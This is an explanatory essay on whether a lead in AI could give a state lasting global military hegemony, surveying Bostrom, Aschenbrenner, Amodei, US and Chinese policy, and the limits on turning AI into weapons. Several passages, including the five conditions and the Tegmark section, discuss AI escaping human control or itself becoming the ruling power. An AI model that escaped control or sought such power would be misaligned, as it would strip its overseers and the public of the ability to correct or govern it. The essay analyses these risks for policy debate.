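# AI and Lasting Global Military Hegemony: The Idea and Its Historical Comparisons

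## What lasting military hegemony means

Lasting military hegemony through artificial intelligence is the idea that the state or alliance leading in advanced AI could turn its lead into military power that no rival could overcome, and keep it for decades or permanently. Some strategists, AI company leaders and officials see this as a goal, and others see it as a danger. The idea combines great-power rivalry under the nuclear threat with the prospect of machines that outthink people. No state has ever held such a position over the whole world, so the evidence comes from theory, what AI can do so far and historical cases that are only partly comparable.

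### The AI terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can do. Definitions differ in how capable the AI must be. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define it as AI that performs most tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, require only human-level or better cognition across a wide variety of tasks, and suspect that nobody may be able to tell when a system has reached that level. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest it may be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs.

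An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research, producing better systems that speed it up further. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which one AI does world-class research at 100 times human pace and its owner runs 10,000 copies. Even if all that labour made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A rival who reached the same starting point a year late would then face a lead that would previously have taken ten years to build. This is why people who expect an explosion care so much about gaps of a few months.

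Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. It determines how many AI workers a country can employ at once. Unlike an algorithm, it occupies buildings that an enemy can find.

### Advantage, decisive advantage, durable advantage

An advantage is any margin over a rival, such as better drones or faster planning. States often gain and lose such margins. A decisive military advantage is the ability to defeat any rival's armed forces, including its nuclear deterrent, with acceptable losses. An advantage is durable if it outlasts rivals' attempts to catch up.

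The size of a military advantage is separate from how long it lasts. The United States has had the world's strongest armed forces since the Cold War ended, but Russia could have answered an attack with nuclear weapons throughout that time, so the American advantage has lasted without being decisive. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. That advantage lasted just four years, and whether it was decisive is disputed.

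Writers on AI often treat an overwhelming advantage and a lasting one as the same thing. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), at the research organisation RAND, trace the race for AGI to the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage", which combines the two. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, adopt a definition of strategic advantage that requires the holder to sustain its position indefinitely, so five years with invincible weapons would not count. They note that the distinction also matters to rivals, because a government that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) similarly separates temporary gains from self-reinforcing ones.

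### Primacy, hegemony and empire

A state has primacy when it is clearly the strongest, even if it cannot impose its will on the others. The United States after 1991 is the standard example. In *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*, Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth put American defence spending in 2009 at $663 billion, about 43 percent of the world total and more than six times China's. This took only 4.3 percent of American GDP. They insist that such figures measure resources, not influence, and that even a lone superpower may fail to get the outcomes it wants.

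Hegemony is a position in which one state or bloc can set the main rules of international politics and no rival can overturn them by force. This definition combines two scholarly uses of the word. In the 1970s, economists and political scientists used it to mean one state's leadership in making and maintaining the system's rules, according to *Hegemony, Hierarchy, and Unipolarity*, an encyclopedia article on the field. The political scientist John Mearsheimer uses a stricter definition in The National Interest's *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, where a hegemon is the only great power in the system. His example is the United States in the Western Hemisphere. In 1823 President Monroe told the European powers to stay out of the Americas, though the United States was too weak to make them. By the end of the century, they played only a minor role there.

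Mearsheimer does not think any country can do this globally, because distant great powers are very hard to conquer across oceans and nationalism makes a hostile population very hard to rule. Joseph Nye, in Project Syndicate's *American Hegemony or American Primacy?*, does not apply the word "hegemony" to the modern United States, because the order it led included less than half the world. Others use the word freely. By the stricter usage, anyone who forecasts a global AI hegemon is forecasting something that has never existed.

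Empire is direct or indirect rule by one political centre over other societies. It usually works through local intermediaries, and Nexon and Wright (2007) use this feature to distinguish empires from hegemonic orders in *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate*. *Is America an Empire?* (Groh and Lockhart, 2015) borrows the sociologist Charles Tilly's description of a centre that tolerates local governments but ensures they provide compliance, tribute and military help. Britain ruled a quarter of humankind in this way, relying heavily on local troops. Nye notes that by 1914 it ranked only fourth among the great powers in both GDP and military personnel. So a state can have an empire without primacy, and the reverse is also possible.

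### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

The central term in the AI argument, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 7* (2014) defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Its holder could use it to form a "singleton". Bostrom's earlier paper *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines that as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control such things as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a machine.

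Lasting hegemony requires much more than winning one war. The Allies defeated Germany in 1918 and were fighting it again twenty-one years later. A victor has beaten one enemy at one time, whereas the holder of a decisive strategic advantage could beat every rival, singly or in coalition, and could also stop new rivals from arising. In Bostrom's account, the leader makes its position permanent by using its technology to keep others from catching up in the fields that matter for its security, and by using surveillance to suppress challenges from within.

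The concept also doesn't require a war. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale points out that if a group of countries ran the only advanced AI project under a treaty with real penalties, the project's leaders would gain such an advantage. Pimpale also asks whether the holder would ever use the weapon, a test that Bostrom left out. A pathogen that killed 99 percent of humanity might serve a terrorist group's aims, but it would give a democracy no usable advantage.

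The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected early on, in comments Grace printed alongside the summary of Bostrom's chapter, that new technologies usually spread through the world, or at least through a wartime coalition, before a small group can exploit them. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. The argument is strong for laboratories and companies but much weaker for states. A country with a fifth of world output, roughly the American share in 2009, would need about a fourfold rise to match all the others combined. A rise of that size is not absurd, though matching the others' output is still a long way from defeating them.

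### Dominance below the nuclear threshold, and above it

Nuclear weapons account for most of the difficulty. A state with a second-strike capability can retaliate after absorbing a first strike, for instance from submarines the attacker could not find. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (a founder of the data company Scale AI) therefore describe two grades of superiority.

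"Superintelligence Strategy" describes two levels of military advantage that AI might give a state. "Subnuclear dominance" would let the state project power widely and subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed in place. Weapons that might provide it include next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance itself and leave rivals subject to one state's will. That would take something like sensors that could find submarines anywhere in the ocean, the ability to pinpoint every mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence good enough to stop the missiles an enemy had left after a first strike.

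Only a strategic monopoly, not subnuclear dominance, fits the definition of a decisive military advantage. A state with subnuclear dominance could defeat a non-nuclear country quickly and might win a limited war against a nuclear one, but it could not safely demand anything that a nuclear rival considered worse than nuclear war, such as disarmament or a change of regime. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give the example of the United States, which might well prevail in an all-out war with China but is unwilling to risk losing a major city. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) draws the same distinction in arms control, separating promises not to change the overall balance of power from promises not to threaten other states' sovereignty and nuclear deterrents even if the balance shifts.

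### Five conditions

A lead in AI could produce lasting global military hegemony only if all of the following are true.

1. The AI lead becomes fielded force able to beat a great power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who conclude from earlier general-purpose technologies that a quick conversion is rather unlikely, since strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons.
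2. The leader can prevent nuclear retaliation or survive it. Patell and Guest say the expected harm must fall below disastrous levels, which would take a whole set of demanding technical achievements. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat.
3. The lead outlasts copying and faster growth elsewhere. Theft alone might make it brief.
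4. The lead survives other states' reactions, which could include alliances, sabotage or war. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), observe that if the United States began clearly pulling away, China might have reason to use force while it still could.
5. Those who claim the power keep control of the AI and of their own state. If the AI escapes control, Rendall and colleagues warn, the AI may itself become the "hierarch". If it obeys, whoever commands it may no longer need to answer to voters, courts or a legislature.

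Advocates tend to make a shorter argument. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) reconstruct it from published statements: automated research produces a lead nobody can close, the lead yields overwhelming weapons, and the weapons neutralise opponents with little loss to their owner. They say this argument depends on the belief that humans will keep control of the AI, and add that the winner's internal stability is uncertain.

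The full claim requires every condition to hold, so moderate doubts about each one add up. Five independent conditions with a 70 percent chance each would all hold about 17 percent of the time. But these conditions are not independent, and what makes one more likely can make another less likely. A very fast intelligence explosion would make it easier to stay ahead of rivals who copy the technology and to surprise a nuclear rival. But Katzke and Futerman argue that losing control of the AI is also most likely in that situation. Rivals who saw the explosion coming would also have the strongest motive to attack first. A slow advance reduces both risks but gives everyone else time to keep up.

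Weaker claims about AI and military power require fewer conditions. The claim that AI will help a state win conventional wars requires only that the state can turn AI into fielded force. Lasting subnuclear dominance also requires that the lead survive copying and rivals' reactions, and that those who hold it stay in charge, but it does not require overcoming nuclear retaliation. A temporary strategic monopoly must overcome both nuclear retaliation and any attempt to stop it, but it seems not to need a durable lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a leader could make a temporary advantage permanent by seizing unexploited sources of power, and a leader could also shut down every competing AI programme by force. On that view, a short lead would be enough if its holder were willing to use it.

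### Testing a historical comparison

Both sides in this debate argue from history, where striking resemblances are easy to find. To test a comparison, it helps to identify the mechanism that produced the historical result and then ask whether AI shares it. For example, analysts at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, attribute Germany's early victories in the Second World War to a new way of organising forces around tanks and radios, which its opponents also had. If they are right, the lesson for AI concerns how well armies reorganise, and a country with the best models could still miss the benefit.

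How well the conquest of Mexico predicts the effects of an AI lead depends on why the Spanish won. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors, and its rivals to the Aztecs they overwhelmed. Readers of Grace's guide argued over the same comparison. One took it as proof that a few hundred men with superior technology can bring down an empire. Others answered that smallpox and other diseases were a major cause of the Aztec defeat, and that local rebels had joined the Spanish in large numbers. If technology was the cause, the parallel with an AI lead is fairly direct. If it was disease, the parallel fails unless the leading state is prepared to use biological weapons. If it was local allies, the main danger is an AI-equipped power that exploits other countries' internal quarrels, and the number of its drones matters less. Under any of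 these explanations, a nuclear-armed state could strike back at the leading state, which the Aztecs could not do to Spain.

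## Who wants an AI-based military lead, and why

American defence planners looked for technology to make up for an enemy's larger numbers long before anyone proposed using AI. They call this an offset strategy and usually count three since the Second World War.

### Three offset strategies

In 1953 President Eisenhower's government faced armies of the Soviet Union and its allies that were much larger than anything NATO was willing to pay for. In 1952 NATO had set a target of more than ninety divisions, but it never came close. Eisenhower's "New Look" policy relied instead on nuclear weapons, both bombs for Soviet cities and smaller warheads for the battlefield, which let him shrink the army. The policy worked best while the Soviet Union could do little to retaliate against the United States. By about 1970 the two nuclear arsenals were roughly equal, so Soviet strength in tanks and other conventional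 forces mattered again.

Harold Brown, the US defence secretary from 1977 to 1981, and William Perry, his head of research, sought to use more accurate weapons to offset the Soviet side's advantage of roughly three to one in conventional weapons. They funded stealth aircraft, precision-guided munitions and sensors that could find tank columns far behind the front, so that far fewer weapons would be needed to destroy the same targets. These weapons had their first large test against Iraq in 1991.

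By 2014 China and Russia had precision missiles of their own. That November Chuck Hagel, then defence secretary, announced a programme that he hoped would grow into a third offset. His deputy, Robert Work, put AI, autonomous systems and teams of people and machines at its centre. Work also warned that rivals could get much of the technology too, because it came from commercial companies.

With each offset strategy, Americans hoped that better weapons would cancel the other side's advantage in numbers. The goal was to deter or win a war in a particular region. The advantage did not last, and a third offset was necessary because others had copied the second. The proposals for AI follow the same reasoning, but some proponents expect AI to provide larger forces as well as better weapons, and some hope for a permanent lead.

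### Aschenbrenner's two-year lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a decisive lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects billions of automated scientists to make decades of progress in military technology within a few years, while robot factories build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Citing the 1991 Gulf War, he argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could decide a war. He thinks the leading side could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used.

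Aschenbrenner wants the lead partly for political reasons. He argues that a dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with machines that never disobey, which would prevent the kinds of coups and revolts that have ended other dictatorships. He writes that he doesn't know what the right values are, so his case doesn't depend on American values being correct. He wants societies that can experiment and correct their mistakes, and he fears that the Chinese Communist Party would put an end to that.

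He also wants a lead because it would allow time for safety work. He thinks superhuman AI will be hard to control, and that a government only two months ahead would not dare to stop and check its systems. A government two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead, perhaps by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion or by moving a large share of its compute from making AI more capable to making it safe.

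Aschenbrenner thinks an early AI treaty with China would collapse because cheating would bring too large an advantage. When the superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each still had thousands of warheads, so a government that secretly built some more would have gained little. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a single secret project could give the cheating country that lead. He would therefore wait until the United States was clearly going to win, and then offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on dangerous AI. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which he says ultimately rests on American military power. Before making that offer, he would protect AI laboratories from spies, build the largest data centres in the United States and bring AI companies into defence work.

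The two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wants for safety would also, by his own account, be enough to destroy a rival's armed forces without heavy losses. Chinese leaders could not easily tell whether America was being cautious or preparing to disarm them. He expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes. His deal would also require China to trust a promise of non-interference from a country it could no longer resist.

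### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also fears permanent dictatorship but gives allies a much larger role. He first described his plan in the essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), in a passage the physicist Max Tegmark quotes in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). An "entente" of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply of chips, scaling up quickly and slowing its adversaries down. It would use military superiority to pressure other countries and offer a share of AI's benefits to those that cooperated. As more countries accepted, the holdouts would eventually be better off giving up the contest. Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991".

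This plan needs only a short lead because the agreements are supposed to outlast that lead. *Life Liberty and Superintelligence*, in Arena Magazine, describes Amodei's vision as perhaps even securing "the long-term hegemony of Western democracies". But 1991 is an odd model for hegemony, because American primacy did not end the nuclear threat. Taken literally, an eternal 1991 would be a lasting lead among states that could still deter one another, which is much less than Aschenbrenner's "complete dominance".

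In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei now expects AI to become the main source of any nation's military and economic power. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines. The coalition he proposes would have more duties than the entente.

Members would freely share chips and the machines that make them. To defend one another against adversaries' AI, they would also share intelligence gathered with AI and work together on drones, cyberdefences, weapons research and secure computing for classified work. Common safety standards would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that escapes control. Amodei also wants members to harmonise their approval of new medicines, so that AI-designed drugs reach patients sooner, and to help one another through any employment crisis that AI causes.

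Outsiders would get neither the chips nor the chip-making equipment, and American export controls would become a joint policy. To join, governments would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home. Amodei's list of safeguards for the United States includes a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against Americans, and rules that place such weapons under the oversight of courts, legislatures and senior officers.

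Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei would start with like-minded democracies and then admit less obvious partners that meet the standards. Ideally every country would join, but if some never do, he wants the democracies to be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" them.

The tone has changed since 2024. The coalition's tasks no longer include scaling quickly, and mutual defence has replaced "robust military superiority". In the same essay, Amodei asks for compulsory testing of the most powerful models and for government power to block their release. Governments outside the coalition would still be under pressure to join, because their neighbours would be pooling the technology that he expects to decide wars, and staying out is meant to become less and less attractive.

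### What American officials ask for

American officials wanted unrivalled military strength before AI became part of the debate, as Pentagon planning in 1992 and the National Security Strategy of 2002 show. They now often use the word "dominance", but they don't always mean the same thing by it.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) presents military strength as one benefit of technological leadership, which is its main goal. The plan opens with a call by President Trump for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It predicts that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's technical standards and gain economically and militarily. Most of its proposals concern permits for data centres, the electricity grid, chip factories, worker training and exports. A short chapter on the armed forces calls for "aggressive" adoption of AI to maintain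 America's "global military preeminence" and for priority access to computing in a national emergency.

A reporter at Breaking Defense, a trade publication, read the plan as describing a winner-take-all contest, mainly with China. The plan compares the contest to the space race, which suggests something milder. Reaching the Moon first in 1969 brought the United States prestige and useful technology, but the Soviet Union went on launching satellites, space stations and missiles. The plan's official web summary is more explicit about duration, urging the government to turn the current lead into "an enduring global alliance".

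The military goal is clearest in the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a 9 January memorandum from Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense). Hegseth orders the military to become an "AI-first" force and to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance". Seven projects lead the effort. Among them, Swarm Forge looks for new ways of fighting with and against AI, Agent Network develops AI agents to help with everything from campaign planning to strikes, and Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Hegseth also wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

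Dominance in this memorandum means continually staying ahead. Hegseth expects a race "for the foreseeable future", measures success by the speed of adoption and wants updates to arrive faster than an enemy can adapt. The memorandum sets no end point and doesn't mention superintelligence or disabling an enemy's nuclear weapons, although some of the projects appear only in a classified annex. The department announced the strategy in *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* as a way to become "the world's undisputed AI-enabled fighting force". In April the Air Force followed with its own plans to "maintain air and space dominance", according to *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*.

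Hegseth's priorities differ from those of Aschenbrenner and Amodei. He writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, which in AI research means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. If that is what he means, he is declining to use the lead to work on alignment, which is what Aschenbrenner wanted it for. Hegseth also wants models without company restrictions on lawful military use, whereas Amodei asks for new limits on what the law allows.

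The third document, the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), asks whether AI could cause a second split like the one that occurred when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. It treats technology exports as the route to "global dominance" and measures success by investment, model performance and adoption. It largely leaves AGI out of its analysis. The estimates it collects for AI's effect on GDP range from about 1 percent to more than 45 percent, so they offer little basis for predicting how far ahead the leader would end up.

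Some of their figures also fit poorly with talk of dominance. They put the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 74 percent in May 2025, based on data covering only a fraction of the total. Yet they call the gap between countries' best models "relatively small", and cite a Microsoft estimate that Israel, which ranked last among the seven countries with a model in the top 200, was only 11 months behind the frontier.

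*Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, by researchers at the National Defense University, describes the Pentagon's strategy as deliberately merging defence modernisation with economic competitiveness. That may be right, but the two aims can still conflict. Exporting chips and models widely helps American companies set standards, but it also strengthens countries that may not stay friendly.

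### China's official position and its military writing

China's government promised in its 2019 defence white paper that China will never seek hegemony, expansion or spheres of influence. In a position paper for a United Nations arms conference in December 2021, Chinese diplomats asked countries, especially the major ones, not to pursue absolute military advantage through AI. Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. Amodei's coalition would clearly be such a group. In July 2025, three days after the White House released its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

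China is nevertheless competing hard. In 2017 its cabinet, the State Council, set the goal of making the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, and linked civilian research to military needs. The same white paper that renounces hegemony says "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" and sets the goal of a world-class military by mid-century. At the Communist Party congress in 2022, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces.

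Chinese officers describe "intelligentized" warfare as the next stage after mechanised war and the networked, "informatized" war of recent decades. In it, AI would help commanders understand a battle, choose among plans and direct large numbers of unmanned weapons. Some officers treat superiority in machine intelligence much as earlier strategists treated command of the sea or air. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study for the Center for a New American Security, Elsa Kania drew on Chinese military sources to describe the idea of a point at which combat becomes too fast for human minds to follow. She found that Chinese strategists had studied the third offset closely and saw AI as a chance to leap ahead of the United States.

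This evidence shows two militaries preparing for the same kind of war, each watching the other's plans. It doesn't prove that China wants to dominate the world. Officers who write in military journals do not set policy, and much of what they describe would be useful in a war over Taiwan. Official promises not to seek hegemony don't rule out that ambition either, since a government can make them sincerely while it is weaker and reconsider when it is stronger.

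### Objections to the goal itself

Tegmark, who leads an AI research group at MIT, accepts that AGI would be immensely powerful and thinks that is why nobody should race for it. He calls the contest a "suicide race" because both sides would lose if either one built AGI, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He argues that if the West races, China will too, and both will cut corners. Since researchers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, he thinks whoever finishes first will probably lose control of it. He complains that most safety work trains models not to *say* bad things but does little to stop them *wanting* bad things. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI.

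Tegmark would put all the effort into "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use for specific purposes, such as medicine, transport or education. Companies would have to show that a system was safe before selling it, as makers of drugs and jet engines do, and any AGI would have to wait for a quantitative safety guarantee. He thinks that the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest and then agree on common ones. He also expects them to strong-arm other countries into adopting these rules. Smaller countries would probably then have to follow rules set by two powers, much as they would have to follow one power's rules if it dominated alone.

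The disagreement with Amodei is partly about how likely a loss of control is and partly about what China would do if America held back. Suppose, for illustration, that whoever builds AGI first has a 30 percent chance of losing control of it. If China will build it regardless, American restraint doesn't reduce that risk, and it gives China the 70 percent chance of keeping control, so racing looks sensible. But if a race would raise the risk to 60 percent, and China would hold back if America did, racing looks absurd. Two people who agree about the danger of the technology can therefore disagree about racing because only one of them expects China to return American restraint.

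Another objection, which would apply even if the AI were perfectly obedient, is that a government pursuing the kind of lead Aschenbrenner describes might make its own citizens safer for a time but also make a great war more likely. Political scientists call this problem the "security dilemma": one country's efforts to protect itself can make others feel less safe, so they arm in turn, leaving everyone worse off. The United States and the Soviet Union acted on this idea when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972. A good enough missile shield would have made a first strike tempting, so both sides agreed to stay vulnerable. A government that sought a decisive lead through AI would be rejecting that bargain.

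A lead might also achieve less than its supporters expect. American forces had far better technology than the Taliban for twenty years, yet the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021. Most wars are limited ones in which political will and local support matter a great deal and the stronger side rarely uses everything it has. Supporters of an AI lead could fairly reply that their aim is to defeat or deter another great power. But the war in Afghanistan does weaken the broader claim that the leader could shape the world as it liked.

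Other critics distrust the people who would hold the lead, or the way they talk. A writer in Current Affairs accuses Amodei of a "shockingly simplistic" division between good democracies and bad autocracies, and objects to giving such power to an American military that has recently been used against other countries. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, compares the whole debate to religious prophecy about the end of the world. The comparison fits some of the prose but has no bearing on whether the forecasts are correct.

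### The answer that a rival would lead instead

Supporters answer nearly all these objections by arguing that if the democracies hold back, someone worse will take the lead. In a later post, Tegmark describes a camp within AI safety that regards superintelligence as inevitable and concludes that its own side should build it first. Aschenbrenner points to the Chinese Communist Party's record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs and the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, and asks what such a government would do with an army that never refuses an order. Amodei similarly argues that repression might become permanent.

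The argument is strong if China is racing for superintelligence. In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote of what would happen "if and when" China's leaders woke up to AGI, so by his account China had not yet joined the race, though he thought it prudent to assume that it would. Acting on that assumption can help make it true, because an American push for a decisive lead is among the things most likely to persuade Beijing that it needs one.

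Even if China is racing, America does not necessarily need a lasting lead. A country can stop a rival from dominating the world by keeping it from getting too far ahead, and two evenly matched powers could each do this. Aschenbrenner argues that an even race is the most dangerous kind because neither side can risk slowing down. But this only justifies a lead until the AI is under control, and he partly concedes this by proposing a deal with China. The case for keeping the lead after that has to rest on distrust of the other government, and there is no obvious point at which that distrust would end.

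The proposals differ most in how long they expect the advantage to last.

| Proponent | Aim | Means | Expected duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Prevail over authoritarian states and gain time for safety | Secure laboratories, data centres in the United States, a late deal with China | A lead of about two years, then a non-proliferation regime with no end date |
| Amodei in 2024 | A clear advantage for democracies | Control of chips, fast scaling, military superiority, shared benefits | Possibly temporary, in the hope of an "eternal 1991" |
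| Amodei in 2026 | Leadership by democracies and protection from AI-powered repression | Shared supply chain, denial to outsiders, mutual defence, conditions for entry | Open-ended, ideally until every country joins |
| The White House | Technological dominance, with economic and military benefits | Deregulation, infrastructure, exports, military adoption | An "enduring" alliance |
| Council of Economic Advisers | Economic leadership | Investment, energy, deregulation, technology exports | No date |
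| Department of War | Military AI dominance | Rapid adoption, seven lead projects, constant model updates | A race "for the foreseeable future" |
| Chinese government | Leadership in AI and a world-class military, while renouncing hegemony | State planning, civilian research with military uses, "intelligentized" forces | Targets for 2030 and mid-century |

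## How an AI lead would become military power

These plans all assume that the country with the best AI will also have the strongest armed forces. But an AI model is software, and *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) points out that AGI would have a military effect only once somebody connected it to hardware or infrastructure, such as fighter jets or water plants. How long that takes depends on what AI is supposed to improve. A new submarine would take longer than a cyberattack because it has to be built in a shipyard by thousands of skilled workers.

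### Three pathways and five mechanisms

*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes three ways AI can affect national power: it can change how easily countries can use or resist force, which resources they need to be strong, and how well their leaders understand what others are doing. The effects may be indirect. The marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors work out their longitude, was invented for merchant ships, but it also allowed European navies to reach coasts that had been safe from them.

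The OpenAI researchers interviewed former generals, defence officials and heads of weapons laboratories, many of whom thought that adoption would matter most. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told them that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process", or how well the armed forces absorb it. By the researchers' rough estimate, the United States has more than five million AI chips, enough to produce in a single day several times as much text as all the books ever written. They see no sign that this output has yet changed the foundations of national power. One explanation they offer is that people are using AI the way factory owners first used electricity, replacing the old central source of power and changing nothing else.

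In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes assumes that AGI arrives and asks how it might strengthen or weaken the United States or China. He proposes five mechanisms: faster economic growth and greater productive capacity, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects. Some of these could hurt the country that gets AGI first. Loss of control could be a disaster for that country, and Stokes wants programmes to cushion AGI's effects at home because he worries about social cohesion.

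Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A government would have to apply it to specific valuable tasks, and do so cost-effectively compared with the alternatives. He warns that sometimes this might not work at all. An army short of artillery shells, for example, might gain less from a brilliant AI planner than from another shell factory.

### Weapons research and the 12-year programme

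In research, AI can suggest materials and designs, run simulations and connect findings from distant fields. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, which would fit a century of advances into the decade to 2040, while the US Navy was still putting its next class of missile submarines to sea.

Nobody knows whether a speed-up of that size is realistic. Microsoft's chief executive hopes to compress 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science down, because researchers may keep wrong theories for longer if AI can make good predictions from them. Pruet and colleagues think the case for acceleration is getting stronger, but they found very few measurements. They also note that AI has advanced most on problems with clear right and wrong answers.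 A computer can check a mathematical proof, but engineers have to fly a missile to find out whether it works.

Research is also only one part of making a weapon. According to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, major American weapons programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and that average will probably rise.

Suppose that a 12-year programme spends 4 years on design and 8 on testing and production. If AI makes design ten times faster, design takes 0.4 years and the whole programme takes 8.4, a reduction of only 30 percent. Even instant design would leave 8 years of work. The parts of a job that have not been sped up limit how fast the whole can go, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

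The result changes a great deal if AI also shortens testing and production.

| Speed-up in testing and production | Design | Testing and production | Whole programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 years | 8 years | 8.4 years |
| Twice as fast | 0.4 years | 4 years | 4.4 years |
| Four times as fast | 0.4 years | 2 years | 2.4 years |
| Ten times as fast | 0.4 years | 0.8 years | 1.2 years |

Doubling the speed of testing and production saves another 4 years, more than the tenfold improvement in design saved. Progress at test ranges and factories is therefore at least as useful as progress in laboratories for predicting how soon AI will produce new weapons.

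AI could shorten testing by replacing some physical trials with simulated ones. Engineers can build a "digital twin", a computer model of a weapon that they update with data from the real one. But GAO found that few programmes were building proper digital twins or testing a complete digital prototype in simulated combat conditions. A simulation of a new kind of weapon also needs data from physical tests, because nobody yet knows how the real weapon behaves.

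Faster research might also save time outside the design stage. Of 40 programmes that joined a fast-track scheme between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with technologies that weren't ready, which then caused delays. AI could reduce such delays if it solved those problems before a programme began.

A slow programme postpones a lead but does not necessarily destroy it. If a rival gets the same AI two years later and faces the same delays, its weapon will also arrive two years later. But the rival will have had more than eight years to notice the leader's project, steal the plans or prepare a defence. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of about two years could decide a war. For that to happen, the leader would have to field new weapons within those two years, which in this example would take a fivefold speed-up in testing and production on top of the tenfold one in design.

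### Mass production

Aschenbrenner also expects robot factories to produce billions of drones. AI could simplify designs, schedule work and control the robots, but the factories would still need motors, batteries, chips and explosives. Chemistry may remove some shortages. Pruet and colleagues mention efforts to use AI to produce rare earth elements more efficiently and find substitutes for them. They compare this to the Haber-Bosch process, which reduced Germany's need for imported saltpetre to make explosives, though Germany still had to build the chemical plants.

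Production matters because modern war destroys equipment quickly. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a paper for Perry World House, the political scientist Alex Weisiger argues that no system would survive long in a battle between evenly matched armies. An army with AGI would need constant replacements, and the rate of resupply would limit what it could do.

Suppose an army has 100,000 drones, loses 5 percent of them each day and receives 2,000 new ones a day. The fleet shrinks toward 40,000, where daily losses equal deliveries. After two months about 43,000 are left, and the size of the original stockpile hardly matters. AI could help by making the drones harder to destroy or the factories more productive. Halving the loss rate or doubling production would let the army sustain 80,000 drones. A country with much better AI but little industry could therefore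 lose to one with adequate AI and far more factories.

### Cyber operations

An AI lead should improve cyber operations early because they don't depend on manufacturing new weapons. By 2026 the strongest models could find serious flaws in widely used software much faster than human specialists alone. Pruet and colleagues give cybersecurity as an example of "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary abilities in a narrow area.

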